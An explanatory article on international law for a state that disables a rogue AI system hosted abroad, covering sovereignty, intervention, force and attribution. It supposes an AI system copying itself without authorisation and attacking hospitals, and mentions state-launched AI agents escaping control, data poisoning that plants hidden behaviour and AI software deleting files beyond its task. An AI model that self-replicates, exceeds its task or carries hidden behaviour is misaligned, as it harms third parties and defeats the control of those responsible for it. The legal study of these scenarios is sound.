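# International law on cross-border action against foreign AI infrastructure

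## What would a state be doing if it shut down an AI system abroad, and which rules apply?

Cross-border action against foreign AI infrastructure means that one state acts, physically or over a network, to stop an AI system running on computers in another state's territory. No treaty deals with this. Whether it is lawful depends on general rules of international law, most of which states developed with soldiers, ships and, more recently, hackers in mind. Under those rules, the answer depends on what the acting state does to the machines and on what the other state knew and did beforehand.

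Suppose a company in State C builds an AI system, and a copy of it is now running without the company's authorisation on 40 rented servers in State B. Those servers are in a data centre of 10,000 servers, which 300 customers in 12 countries share. From there, the system is disrupting hospital networks in State A without State B's knowledge.

State A, the acting state, wants the system shut down. State B is the host state, and State C is the developer's state. The scenario is plausible, since an AI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal in 2026. It differs from proposals to threaten rival AI projects with sabotage because no government here is running the system or wants it running.

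### The four actions

State A has four options, and they do quite different things to the machines.

1. Deleting the AI system's files remotely. Operators in State A get into the 40 servers with stolen credentials or through a software flaw, stop the running program and erase its files. The ones that matter most are the model weights, the very large files of numbers that make up a trained model. The servers themselves keep working, and whoever rents them could load something else the same afternoon.
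2. Disabling its servers. The operators make the 40 machines unable to run anything, for example by wiping the operating system or corrupting the firmware, the low-level code that a machine needs in order to start. A technician can reinstall an operating system. Ruined firmware may mean replacing parts.
3. Taking the whole data centre offline. State A cuts the network connections, or interferes with power or cooling so that everything shuts down. The other 9,960 servers, which have nothing to do with the AI system, go dark too. Most of the hardware probably survives, but a sudden loss of power can corrupt data, and every customer loses service until the data centre's staff restore it.
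4. Striking it physically. A missile, a drone or a planted explosive destroys the equipment and may kill the people who work there.

The four actions are listed from least to most destructive. The more destructive ones are not necessarily more effective, because none of them affects copies of the system in other countries. Deleting files and disabling servers also overlap, since an operator who deletes the wrong directory can disable a server by accident.

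### The order of the legal questions

The second question lawyers ask is whether State A had a good reason. They take the order of their questions from the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility (the ILC Articles), which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted over several decades.

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. For State A, attribution is easier to establish than breach. Military and intelligence operators are organs of the state, so their conduct is the state's conduct, even when they exceed their orders. Hiring a security firm doesn't avoid attribution, because the Articles also cover private parties who act on a state's instructions.

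The remaining question is whether State A would breach an obligation it owes to State B. The answer isn't in the Articles, because they contain only secondary rules. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2007) distinguished these rules, which govern what happens once a state has broken an obligation, from primary rules, which set out what states must and must not do. The primary rules at issue here are respect for sovereignty, the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs and the ban on force. Each of the four actions needs to be checked against them separately.

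At this stage, a warrant from State A's own courts or a statute authorising the operation makes no difference, because under Article 3 only international law decides whether an act is wrongful. It also doesn't matter that State A meant no harm to State B. The Commission wrote that only the act matters unless the particular obligation has a mental element. Whether a breach requires damage also depends on the obligation.

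If there is a breach, State A's good reason for acting becomes relevant next, as a possible circumstance precluding wrongfulness. The Commission described these circumstances as a shield against an otherwise well-founded claim and listed six: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. Force majeure and distress are of little use to State A. Force majeure requires that something beyond the state's control made it materially impossible to comply, and State A is acting by choice. Distress applies when the person acting has no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care. The usual example is a pilot who makes an emergency landing on foreign soil. State A could try to stretch this to its hospital patients, but those patients are not in the care of the people carrying out the shutdown.

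Under Article 26, circumstances that preclude wrongfulness, such as consent, never cover a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may not depart even by agreement. Lawyers commonly count the ban on aggression as such a norm, which matters for a physical strike. Under Article 20 of the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), consent precludes wrongfulness only in relation to the state that gave it. If State B agrees to an operation that takes down the whole data centre, other states whose rights the operation infringes keep whatever claims they have.

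If nothing precludes the wrongfulness, State A must stop the act if it is continuing and make reparation, which can mean restoring what it destroyed, paying for it or formally acknowledging the wrong. If State A refuses, State B may eventually take countermeasures of its own. Even if a plea succeeds, Article 27 leaves open whether the acting state owes compensation for material loss, so State A could be justified in wiping the 40 servers and still have to pay for them.

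### Where the rules come from

The UN Charter is the only relevant treaty that nearly every state has joined. Article 2(4) bans the threat or use of force between states, and Article 51 preserves self-defence against an armed attack. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen count only three exceptions to the ban: the consent of the affected state, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence. On their view, a state can no longer rely on countermeasures or necessity once its operation amounts to force.

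Most of the rest is customary international law, which binds states even if they haven't signed anything. A rule becomes custom when states generally act in a certain way and believe that the law requires or permits it, a belief lawyers call opinio juris. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, points out that states don't settle custom by majority vote, and that the practice and beliefs of specially affected states carry particular weight. A state that breaks a rule and denies it doesn't undo the rule, but one that claims a right to act that way begins to weaken it.

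Customary law on cyber operations is hard to determine because governments keep most of their operations secret, so lawyers rely on what governments publish. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Law Toolkit 2025 Update Strengthens Global Legal Framework for Cybersecurity* counts 35 states with national positions on international law in cyberspace, plus common positions from the African Union and the European Union. The legal weight of these statements is unsettled. Rain Liivoja, writing about the law of armed conflict in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), treats them as opinio juris at a minimum and considers broader treaty reform in that field unrealistic for now.

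The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, decides disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction. Its judgments bind only the parties, but international lawyers base arguments on them in other disputes too. They most often cite *Nicaragua* (1986), which concerned United States support for the contras, an armed group fighting the Nicaraguan government.

The ILC Articles, which the Commission adopted in 2001, are not a treaty; the UN General Assembly only took note of them. The Commission described them as partly codification and partly "progressive development", so it did not present every article as existing law. The attribution rules, Articles 4 to 11, are the best established. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, a joint report by Chinese and European lawyers, conclude that these rules reflect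 custom. They cite a UN survey that found 163 cases referring to the Articles between 2001 and early 2016, and later surveys that found 86, 83 and 88. Citations by courts are not state practice, but states also plead these rules against each other.

The Tallinn Manual has no official status. Nineteen experts wrote the current version, Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), under the direction of the American law professor Michael Schmitt. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Estonia hosted the project. According to the CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page, the book represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO, the centre or any state. Government lawyers still use it heavily, but not all states accept its contents. Kurosaki thinks the African Union's position, taken on behalf of 55 states, makes the Manual hard to defend as a statement of current customary law on unauthorised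 access to foreign networks.

In 2021 the CCDCOE invited experts to contribute to a third edition, again with Schmitt as director. That edition does not seem to have come out yet, since Kurosaki in July 2026 and Liivoja in September 2026 both still worked from 2.0. A rule from the Tallinn Manual is therefore best read as the view of nineteen well-regarded lawyers in 2017.

### Attribution when no state directs the system

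Attribution was easy for State A's own operation. It is much harder for what the AI system is doing to State A's hospitals.

Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attribution. Technical attribution traces an operation to particular machines and methods. Political attribution is a government publicly blaming someone. Legal attribution makes conduct count as the act of a state, and countermeasures depend on it. In an ordinary cyber dispute, much of the difficulty is technical attribution. Here, State A may know exactly which 40 machines carried out the attack and still have no state to hold responsible.

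The AI system is not one of State B's organs, and no law of State B empowers it to exercise public authority. Article 8 also attributes conduct to a state if it is carried out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, but the test for control is strict. In *Nicaragua* the Court found that the United States had financed and supported the contras, but it refused to attribute their conduct in general to the United States, which would have required "effective control" of the specific operations. In *Tadić* (1999), the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, "overall control", for organised armed groups. Chen and colleagues think it premature to say that the looser test governs cyber operations. The choice of test hardly matters for the 40 servers, because no state has either kind of control.

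A company's conduct also does not become State C's conduct merely because the company is incorporated there. In the International Law Commission's view, even state ownership is not enough unless the company was exercising public powers or the state was using its ownership to bring about the particular result.

Under Article 11, State B could still be responsible for the AI system's conduct if it acknowledges and adopts that conduct as its own. Chen and colleagues cite the Tallinn Manual's suggestion that a state may do this by using its cyber capabilities to shield a private operation from attempts to stop it. A host state would run that risk if it learned of the AI system and then defended it against State A, but not if it knew nothing about the system.

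A more basic problem is that an AI system no one is directing is neither a person nor a group of persons. The Commission wrote that an act of state "must involve some action or omission by a human being or group", and Article 8 likewise refers to a "person or group of persons".

It is often enough to treat AI as a tool and look for the person behind it. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, gives the example of a spying campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic believed to be Chinese state-sponsored had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool to break into large companies and government agencies with minimal human supervision. People had still picked the targets, so the ordinary attribution rules can still apply. Some workshop participants concluded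 that AI changes cyber operations in degree but not in kind, and that existing law is adequate. Others wanted to keep the question open as the technology develops.

The first group is probably right about AI used as a tool. But in the hypothetical case, either the system copied itself and nobody is behind it, or someone with no link to any government stole it. Private conduct alone is not attributable to a state, so looking for a person behind the system would not identify a responsible state in either case.

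Attribution is harder if a government launched the system and then lost control of it, a danger that *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) treats as a credible path to catastrophe. The decision to launch is clearly an act of that state, but it is less clear whether the state is also responsible for what the system then does against its instructions. The Commission considered that acts under a state's effective control remain attributable even if the people involved ignored particular instructions. Schmitt and Watts (2016), in *Beyond State-Centrism*, take the opposite view of a hacker group that disregards its orders. Both were writing about people, and it seems more natural to treat software as equipment of the unit that launched it, since otherwise a state could reduce its responsibility by building worse controls.

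State A still has options, but they are limited. Only states can violate sovereignty, as Schmitt and Watts stress, so in law no state has wronged State A through the attack on its hospitals, however bad the damage. But once State A's operators log in to the 40 servers, State A is acting on the territory of State B, which has so far done nothing wrong. State A could take countermeasures only if State B itself committed a wrong, such as doing nothing after State A had told it about the servers. Necessity does not depend on attributing the attack to a state. Lawyers have argued since 2001 about whether self-defence does when the attacker is not a state.

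## Does entering a foreign server breach the host state's sovereignty?

Sovereignty is a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. Foreign soldiers and police officers may not enter that territory without permission, even if they damage nothing. State A's operators, however, enter the 40 servers in State B without leaving their desks, and the servers may still work normally after the operators log out. Governments disagree about whether this breaches State B's sovereignty, and a few doubt that sovereignty is a rule anyone can breach over a network.

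Those who doubt that sovereignty is a rule treat it as a principle that underlies narrower rules, such as the bans on force and on coercive intervention. On their view, a state does wrong only when it breaks one of those narrower rules. If sovereignty is itself a rule, breaching it is an internationally wrongful act. The distinction matters because hostile cyber operations seldom reach the thresholds of the narrower rules. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2017), which defends the rule, says sovereignty is the only rule that the vast majority of state cyber operations could breach.

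According to *Mapping the Position…*, 27 states have set out views on sovereignty individually, and the members of the African Union have done so jointly. Most accept that sovereignty is a rule that states can breach, but they disagree more about how much a state must do inside a foreign network to breach it. *越境サイバー行動により生じる主権侵害の評価基準* (Yamaguchi, 2026), a Japanese study of that threshold, distinguishes governments that consider unauthorised access enough from those that look for harmful effects.

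### Unauthorised access as a breach in itself

The African Union takes the strictest position. Its Peace and Security Council unanimously adopted the *Common African Position on the Application of International Law* (2024) on 29 January 2024, and the provisions on sovereignty are in the CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*. Under paragraph 16, "any unauthorized access by a State" to infrastructure on foreign territory is unlawful, even if it causes no harm. Under paragraph 15, which almost describes State A's plan, a state may not exercise enforcement authority abroad in response to unlawful cyber activity coming from there, even if the enforcement causes no harm. The African Union reserved its position on countermeasures and necessity, so State A might still have a defence.

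The main argument for treating entry as a breach of sovereignty is that a right to enter foreign networks would in practice belong to the few states with the technical capability to use it. The African Union took this reasoning from the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel* judgment (1949). In October 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed 44 people. Three weeks later, the Royal Navy swept the mines without Albania's consent, saying it needed them as evidence. The Court held Albania responsible for the explosions because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning, but still found that the minesweeping violated Albania's sovereignty. State A's case is weaker than Britain's in that State B knows nothing about the AI system, but stronger in that a login is a much less obvious intrusion than a fleet in territorial waters.

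Kevin Jon Heller welcomed the African position in *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Opinio Juris, 2024). Yamaguchi summarises his simpler argument, that a server is a physical object on a state's territory and protecting it is no different from protecting a building. This leaves open whether the host state or the server's operator must authorise entry, but State A, using stolen credentials, would have authorisation from neither.

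France is usually grouped with these states. Its defence ministry declared in 2019 that any cyberattack by a state on French systems, or "any effects produced on French territory by digital means", breaches sovereignty, according to the CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*. *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019), on the law blog Opinio Juris, argued that focusing on the break-in rather than its results has merit, because most computer emergency teams and criminal codes do the same.

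It is doubtful whether France belongs in this group. The same document says less firmly that cyberattacks "may" violate sovereignty, and Yamaguchi finds the French wording too abstract to yield a test. France does say it will assess the gravity of each breach, but it does so to choose a response, not to set a threshold for a violation. According to Lawfare, France's own operations against criminal networks, such as Emotet and EncroChat, would have violated the sovereignty of many states under the French rule.

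China said in 2021 that unauthorised intrusion into network systems on its territory or under its jurisdiction violates its sovereignty, and Iran has taken a similar view. Russia was vaguer in the 2021 United Nations compendium of national positions. It listed sovereign equality, non-intervention and territorial integrity among the principles that apply online, but did not specify when access to a system would breach sovereignty. It also warned against simply extrapolating old concepts and called for a new binding treaty.

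Western governments regularly accuse both countries of breaking into foreign networks. Both deny the accusations and claim no right to break in, so the rule still stands. Yamaguchi offers a less flattering explanation, which is that the contradiction does them little harm and they can invoke the strict rule against other states.

### Damage, loss of function and negligible effects

Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual forbids cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. Under its commentary, whether an operation does so depends mainly on its effects. According to Yamaguchi, almost all the experts agreed that causing physical damage is a breach. Fewer thought the same of causing a loss of functionality without physical damage, for instance when the owner has to reinstall the operating system or data. Only some thought an operation that does neither could be a breach, such as planting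 a backdoor (a hidden way back into a system). Opinio Juris notes that the experts could not agree on whether operations that affect only data are breaches.

Under the Manual's second test, a state breaches another state's sovereignty if it interferes with or takes over that state's inherently governmental functions, such as holding elections or collecting taxes, whether or not it causes damage.

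The case for judging an intrusion by its effects is partly practical. Data constantly crosses borders, often without anyone choosing the route, and attackers deliberately spread their infrastructure over several countries. New Zealand argues that the law of sovereignty has to reflect this, or it will mostly help attackers.

Germany accepts that physical damage is a breach and that substantial software failures may be one, depending on the circumstances. It excludes negligible physical effects and functional impairments "below a certain impact threshold". Canada's 2022 statement is more specific and more favorable to State A. Canada considers that an operation that forces someone to reboot a machine or reinstall its operating system is probably not a breach. It adds that sovereignty does not prevent a state from taking measures with negligible effects against harmful activity by malicious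 cyber actors.

So Canada probably wouldn't treat having to reinstall an operating system as a breach, although the Tallinn Manual gives it as an example of lost functionality. Neither view is unusual. The Czech Republic also excludes negligible effects, and its examples of a breach are a serious power cut affecting thousands of households and ransomware that stops a government from paying pensions. Wiping 40 servers falls somewhere between reinstalling an operating system and causing a power cut on that scale, which is a wide range.

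### The British and American positions

The United Kingdom has declined to accept a separate rule of sovereignty in cyberspace three times: in a speech by its attorney general in 2018, in its 2021 submission to the United Nations, and in another attorney general's speech in 2022. The 2021 submission argues that any prohibition on state conduct must be "clearly established" in custom or in a treaty, and that the general concept of sovereignty is too indefinite to supply one beyond the rule against intervention.

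This argument is stronger than its lack of followers suggests. Custom requires practice as well as statements, and Yamaguchi notes that governments protesting against cyberattacks rarely say the attack broke international law. *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* (2017), by Gary Corn and Robert Taylor, defends the same position by comparing other domains. States developed very different legal regimes for the air, the sea and outer space, so they may develop another for networks. For example, foreign warships have a right of innocent passage through a state's territorial sea, but foreign military aircraft have no such right in the airspace above it.

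The law of the sea has an exception to the ordinary rule about territory because states agreed on one. Until they agree on one for networks, the ordinary rule seems the more natural starting point, and most governments that have stated a position start there.

The United States has avoided taking a firm position. In 2021 it said that remote operations on computers abroad are not a "per se violation of international law", most clearly when they have little or no effect. It also said that an operation without consent could be unlawful "in certain circumstances", even below the thresholds of force and intervention. It did not specify those circumstances or the rule such an operation would break.

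Both governments have an interest in this vagueness because their intelligence agencies routinely enter foreign networks. Lahmann, in *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace*, calls the approach of the United States and its closest intelligence partners "cyber imperialism" and that of China, Russia and Iran "cyber-Westphalia". He considers both incompatible with prevailing legal views.

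### Police powers on foreign territory

A state may make laws about conduct abroad, but it may not enforce them there without the other state's consent. When Israeli agents seized Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960 and took him to Israel for trial, the UN Security Council asked Israel to make reparation to Argentina, although hardly anyone objected to the trial itself. The Tallinn Manual applies the same limit to networks. Police who hack a suspect's computer in another country need that country's consent, even if they damage nothing.

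States have agreed on some narrow exceptions. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets police in one member state access data stored in another if the data are public or if someone with lawful authority to disclose them consents. Neither exception covers deleting anything. The UN cybercrime convention that the General Assembly adopted at the end of 2024 has no equivalent of the consent exception. Russia and China have long opposed spreading the Budapest model.

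Some courts and governments are loosening the limit on enforcement abroad. Norway's Supreme Court held in 2019 that police had not violated foreign sovereignty by retrieving a Norwegian company's data from servers abroad, partly because the search had so little effect there. Canada says remote activity with negligible effects abroad is not extraterritorial enforcement. The Norwegian case gives State A less support, however, because the police were only collecting data and State A wants to destroy something.

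Whether State A would be enforcing the law depends on how one describes the operation. Sakai (2024), in *アクセス・無害化措置と国際法の関係*, a briefing for a Japanese government panel, treats neutralising a server abroad without consent as an exercise of enforcement jurisdiction that may usurp the host state's functions. State A could answer that its military is defending hospitals and not investigating anyone. A warrant from its own courts might weaken that argument, because it would be good evidence that State A was doing police work in State B.

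### Coercive intervention

Every government in this dispute, including the United Kingdom and the United States, accepts the rule against intervention. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua* that an act breaches this rule only if it involves coercion and concerns a matter that the other state may decide freely, such as its political or economic system. Altering the results of another country's election is the standard example.

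A shutdown usually isn't coercive. State B doesn't know that the AI system exists and has decided nothing about it, so State A isn't trying to change any of State B's decisions. Sakai argues more generally that breaking through firewalls and passwords is not intervention unless it is accompanied by coercion. For Germany, coercion means that the other state's will is "manifestly bent", and the acting state must also intend to intervene in that state's internal affairs.

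Under the African Union's wider definition, a policy designed to restrain another state's will can be enough, even if it fails or leaves that state some freedom of choice. One could also argue that State A takes away State B's choice about which programs may run on its territory. That argument seems weak when State B never had the chance to choose. It would be much stronger if State B had learned of the system, decided to keep it running for study, and then found it gone.

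Taking the data centre offline could also become intervention if State A kept it offline until State B passed an AI law. Even without such a demand, the shutdown might count as intervention because of the damage to other customers. The United Kingdom lists attacks on another state's essential medical services as a possible example, and the United States mentions coercive interference with a state's ability to protect its population's health. If State B's hospitals are among the 300 customers, the shutdown could harm them in roughly the way the AI system harmed State A's hospitals. At least on the German view, this might still not be intervention if State A did not intend to interfere in State B's internal affairs.

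### The four actions under each view

The table leaves out the United States because that country has not said enough to fill a column. The table's entries apply only if State A is not exercising police powers.

| Action | Any access is a breach (African Union, China) | Damage or loss of function (Tallinn Manual) | Negligible effects excluded (Canada, Germany) | No separate rule (United Kingdom) |
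|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the AI system's files | Breach | Disputed | Probably no breach | No breach unless coercive |
| Disabling the 40 servers | Breach | Probably a breach | Depends on the repair needed | No breach unless coercive |
| Taking the data centre offline | Breach | Breach | Very probably a breach | Possible breach through intervention |
| Striking it physically | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach of the ban on force |

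The views differ most about the two least destructive actions. Deleting the files only stops the servers from running a program that nobody was entitled to run there. State A would probably need no justification for that on the Canadian view, but on the African view it would need one just to enter the servers. Even governments that look at effects disagree about disabling the servers. Canada would probably see no breach if a technician can reinstall the operating system in an afternoon, but if the operators ruin the firmware and State B's data centre has to replace parts, the operation starts to look like physical damage.

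The African Union says that an operation against servers in one country may also breach the sovereignty of a third state if it causes a loss of functionality there. The data centre has customers in 12 countries, so if State A takes it offline, State A could face complaints from several other states as well as State B.

No court is likely to settle which view is correct before State A has to act, and State B will judge the operation by its own view. A careful legal adviser in State A would therefore assume that even a deletion is a breach, and look for State B's consent or some other justification.

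### Kurosaki's paradox

States that favour a high threshold want room for their own operations abroad, but the threshold also applies to operations against them. Kurosaki argues that AI has made this trade-off much worse. The United Kingdom now calls AI computing infrastructure a set of "critical strategic assets", and the United States briefly put export controls on advanced model weights on national security grounds. Yet a foreign agency can copy those weights without damaging anything, coercing anyone or disrupting the AI system. Poisoning training data to teach a model hidden malicious behaviour may cause no visible harm for years. Kurosaki argues that the victim state then can't clearly call the intrusion unlawful, so it has no clear basis for countermeasures. It could still impose sanctions, expel diplomats or try to plead necessity.

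The argument works well for theft but less well for a shutdown. A company notices immediately when its model disappears from its servers, and its government can say that a working service has stopped. That claim is stronger than State B's in the hypothetical case, where the deleted program had no right to be there.

"Unprotected" also overstates the US position, because the United States has left itself room to call a particular theft unlawful without reversing that position. The United Kingdom would find that harder, though it said in its 2021 statement that states with different views of sovereignty can still agree that a particular operation was wrongful.

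An argument Austria made in 2024 would protect AI infrastructure without making every unauthorised login a breach. Austria said that espionage violates sovereignty because a victim who discovers it has to shut the system down, clean it and run a temporary replacement. Kurosaki counts this as an extension of the strict view. Yamaguchi reads it as an argument from effects, which seems closer to Austria's reasoning, since the breach depends on what the victim has to do afterwards. The argument would cover the theft of model weights, at least once the victim discovered it. It would also count against State A, because a data centre in State B that found traces of State A's operators might have to check far more than 40 machines.

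Kurosaki expects customary law to move towards the strict view. The African Union's position gives him some support, since it treats spying on foreign servers as a violation even when it does no harm. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) welcomes that position. Yamaguchi doubts that the two sides will converge. Western governments are giving their police and armed forces powers to disable attackers' servers abroad, as Japan did with a 2025 law, and a threshold makes those powers easier to defend.

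Yamaguchi is probably right for the near future, since governments rarely pass such laws and then adopt a legal view that makes every use of them a breach. But governments still face the choice Kurosaki describes, because one that adopts the strict view to protect its own AI data centres gives up its easiest argument for deleting a dangerous AI system from data centres abroad.

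## When does disabling servers count as a use of force or an armed attack?

If State A's operation only breaches State B's sovereignty, State A can still try to justify it with a plea such as necessity. Corn and Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute, take the view that neither necessity nor countermeasures can justify an operation that amounts to a use of force. State A therefore has good reason to stay below the threshold in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter.

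State B will care more about the higher threshold of armed attack, because Article 51 allows it to respond with force only if State A's operation reached that threshold. In that case, State B's allies may join in, and the response need not be limited to cyber operations. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024) found wide agreement among governments that a state may answer a cyber armed attack with conventional weapons, as long as its response is necessary and proportionate. Below that threshold, State B is limited to peaceful responses such as sanctions and countermeasures.

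Timing also limits State B's ability to respond with force. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, one state's intelligence service blacks out part of another state's power grid. The victim state traces the cause only after restoring power, when force is no longer necessary to repel the operation. State B could face the same problem, because a deletion takes minutes and State B might discover it only weeks later.

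### The scale and effects test

The UN Charter bans the use of force but defines neither "force" nor "armed attack". According to CCDCOE's *Use of force*, the drafters rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond armed force, which is why trade sanctions don't breach it. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the ban covers force by any weapon. Governments therefore judge a cyber operation mainly by its effects rather than by the tools used.

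The "scale and effects" test comes from *Nicaragua*, where the International Court of Justice used it to distinguish an armed attack from a mere frontier incident. The court described armed attacks as "the most grave forms of the use of force" and separated them from less grave forms. It also held that the United States had used force by arming and training the contras, although supplying weapons is not itself an armed attack. An act can therefore be a use of force even if it doesn't directly damage anything.

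The Tallinn Manual extends the scale and effects test from armed attacks to uses of force, the lower threshold. Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would be a use of force. Under Rule 71, scale and effects also determine whether a cyber operation is an armed attack. Schmitt and Pakkam found no state that objects to this approach, and NATO and the African Union have both adopted it.

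The comparison works well for a hacked dam that floods a town, but less well for an operation with no obvious physical equivalent. For those cases, the experts listed thirteen factors they expected governments to weigh, including severity, immediacy, directness, invasiveness, how measurable the effects are, military character, state involvement and the nature of the target. Another is whether the law generally permits that kind of act, as it does economic sanctions. Severity is the only factor that can be decisive by itself. The Dutch government, which endorses the approach, stresses that these factors are not binding legal criteria.

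Most of the factors count towards calling State A's operation a use of force, even if it only deletes the AI system's files. State A's military operators would break into someone else's machines, and the effect would be immediate, direct and easy to measure. But the deletion would still fall well below the threshold because its severity is low. The servers would still work, and only an unauthorised program would be gone.

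Lawyers disagree about whether Article 2(4) covers every use of force, however small. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, argues that including very minor force trivialises the ban and that the harm must be reasonably serious, though he concedes that state practice is divided. He also thinks that merely entering a foreign network is not force, even with software capable of an attack. States don't treat a military aircraft's intrusion into their airspace as force either.

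### The gap between force and armed attack

Most governments that have addressed the question follow the Court and accept that some uses of force are not armed attacks. France, Germany, Brazil, Switzerland, Denmark and the African Union all do. A state that suffers one of these lesser uses of force has been wronged but may not answer with force. Finland keeps the distinction because, in its view, the Charter exists to prevent escalation.

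The United States rejects the Court's distinction between a use of force and an armed attack. In its view, any illegal use of force can give the victim a right of self-defence, and the requirements of necessity and proportionality are enough to prevent an excessive response. Schmitt and Pakkam call this position an outlier and found no other state that has publicly adopted it for cyber operations. Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany's *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), however, mentions other governments and commentators who dispute the distinction.

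The American position has some appeal for a state facing repeated small attacks. But if State B adopted it, an operation by State A that only just counted as force could expose State A to a forcible response that most other governments would consider unlawful.

### When machines stop working but nothing breaks

State A's operators might stop the servers without damaging hardware. Few governments say outright that force requires physical damage, but Israel and the United States come close. Israel gives the example of hacking a railway's controls to make trains collide, although it leaves room to reconsider its view of operations that cause no physical damage. US Defense Department lawyers ask whether the operation causes injury or damage that would count as force if a missile or mine had caused it.

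France "does not rule out" that an operation without physical effects may be a use of force. It would consider who was behind the operation and whether they were military, how deep the intrusion went, its actual or intended effects, and the nature of the target. The Netherlands also does not rule out that an operation with a very serious financial or economic impact may be a use of force. Norway says the same term may cover ransomware or other sabotage against power grids, telecommunications or banks. Ireland includes operations that cause significant loss of function in critical infrastructure. Italy calls the question controversial but sees a case for including operations without physical effects, because an attacker can now interrupt essential services without damaging anything.

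This argument is good but limited. A hospital that can't open its patient records is in much the same position whether the server has burned or stopped working. Buchan accepts the argument for loss of function and for deleted data, but not for purely economic harm, because he thinks Article 2(4) is about violence. His position shows how far opinion has moved since 2012, when his *Cyber Attacks* described it as widely accepted that force requires physical damage.

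State practice has changed less. According to CCDCOE, no victim of a non-destructive operation against critical infrastructure had called it a use of force by 2022. The phrase "does not rule out" also lets a government keep its options open without committing to a rule. CCDCOE considers it doubtful that the power grid case is a use of force, even though tens of thousands of households lose electricity, many for days.

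An armed attack is even harder to establish without physical damage. CCDCOE thinks the lack of destruction in the grid case weighs strongly against finding one, though some of the Tallinn experts would count severe, non-destructive effects on critical infrastructure as an armed attack. Singapore would too, if the outage were sustained and long-term. France is the only state that has clearly said economic damage alone can be enough, and its examples include paralysing "whole swathes of the country's activity". France excludes limited or reversible effects.

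### Stuxnet

The closest precedent for breaking machines with software is Stuxnet, malware that came to light in 2010. It sabotaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz by interfering with their speed. Neither the United States nor Israel has acknowledged responsibility, but The Washington Times (2013) reported that anonymous US officials had attributed it to both countries. The newspaper also reported that, by some estimates, it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by up to two years.

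Stuxnet is the strongest candidate among known cyber operations for a use of force. Arms Control Law's *Stuxnet an “Act of Force” Against Iran* (2013) quotes a report in which Schmitt said the Tallinn experts agreed unanimously that it was an act of force but were divided on whether it was an armed attack. Fidler (2013) assessed the means used, the effects, their gravity and duration, the intent and the context. He found a plausible case that Stuxnet was both a use of force and an armed attack, because it was designed to destroy particular objects in a particular place and reportedly did so.

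Yet no state has formally called Stuxnet a use of force, as Corn and Jensen point out, so the leading precedent consists mostly of lawyers' opinions. Iran's failure to do so doesn't prove that it thought Stuxnet was lawful, since a government may keep quiet to avoid advertising a weakness or coming under pressure to retaliate. Brazil noted in 2021 that it was generally understood that no state had claimed a cyberattack breached the ban on force, and concluded that governments should be careful with analogies to physical attacks.

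State A's operators could corrupt the firmware of the 40 servers until parts need replacing, causing damage roughly like what Stuxnet did to the centrifuges at Natanz. The two cases would differ mainly in scale and importance, since Natanz was central to a national programme and the 40 servers are rented machines in a commercial data centre.

In a factually closer case study by the Australian government, available on the Cyber Policy Portal, a foreign military destroys the servers of another state's military headquarters. The headquarters can no longer communicate with its ships at sea, and replacing the servers will take months. Australia says only that this "may" be an unlawful use of force, so the case for treating the loss of 40 commercial servers as one is much weaker.

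### Harm that nobody intended

An AI system may cause damage that no human planned. Whether the state that launched it has used force depends on whether Article 2(4) requires intention. Most scholars who have written about this think it does. The most common version of their view is that a state breaches Article 2(4) only if it intends to use force against the state it hits.

Their main evidence is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which the United States blamed on outdated maps. China called the bombing a gross violation of its sovereignty but did not expressly invoke the ban on force. Buchan reads the same debate differently. China also called the incident a blatant breach of international law "whether deliberate or not", and Russia said it violated the UN Charter.

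The embassy case seems to be weak evidence for either side, because diplomats protesting against the bombing of an embassy are unlikely to be considering whether a use of force requires intention. Buchan has better evidence in recent government statements on cyber operations. He found none that makes intention a condition, and Australia and New Zealand expressly count effects that were "intended or reasonably expected". Intention may still matter, since the United States lists it among the factors to weigh.

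Buchan would instead use causation to limit a state's responsibility to harm that would not have happened without its conduct and that a reasonable state in its position could have foreseen. Norway looks at how directly the harm followed, and the United States at whether it was a "proximate" result. Buchan considers directness too narrow and proximity too vague.

Buchan gives the example of a surveillance drone that crashes in a storm and hurts people. In his view, the state that launched it has used force if the storm was forecast, but not if it was unforeseeable. Similarly, a state might send AI software to copy data from a foreign network, and the software might start deleting files or shutting down systems. If the state launched it without reasonable confidence about how it would behave, Buchan would hold the state responsible for any forcible effects. The state would still be responsible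 if it took every reasonable precaution but the harm remained foreseeable.

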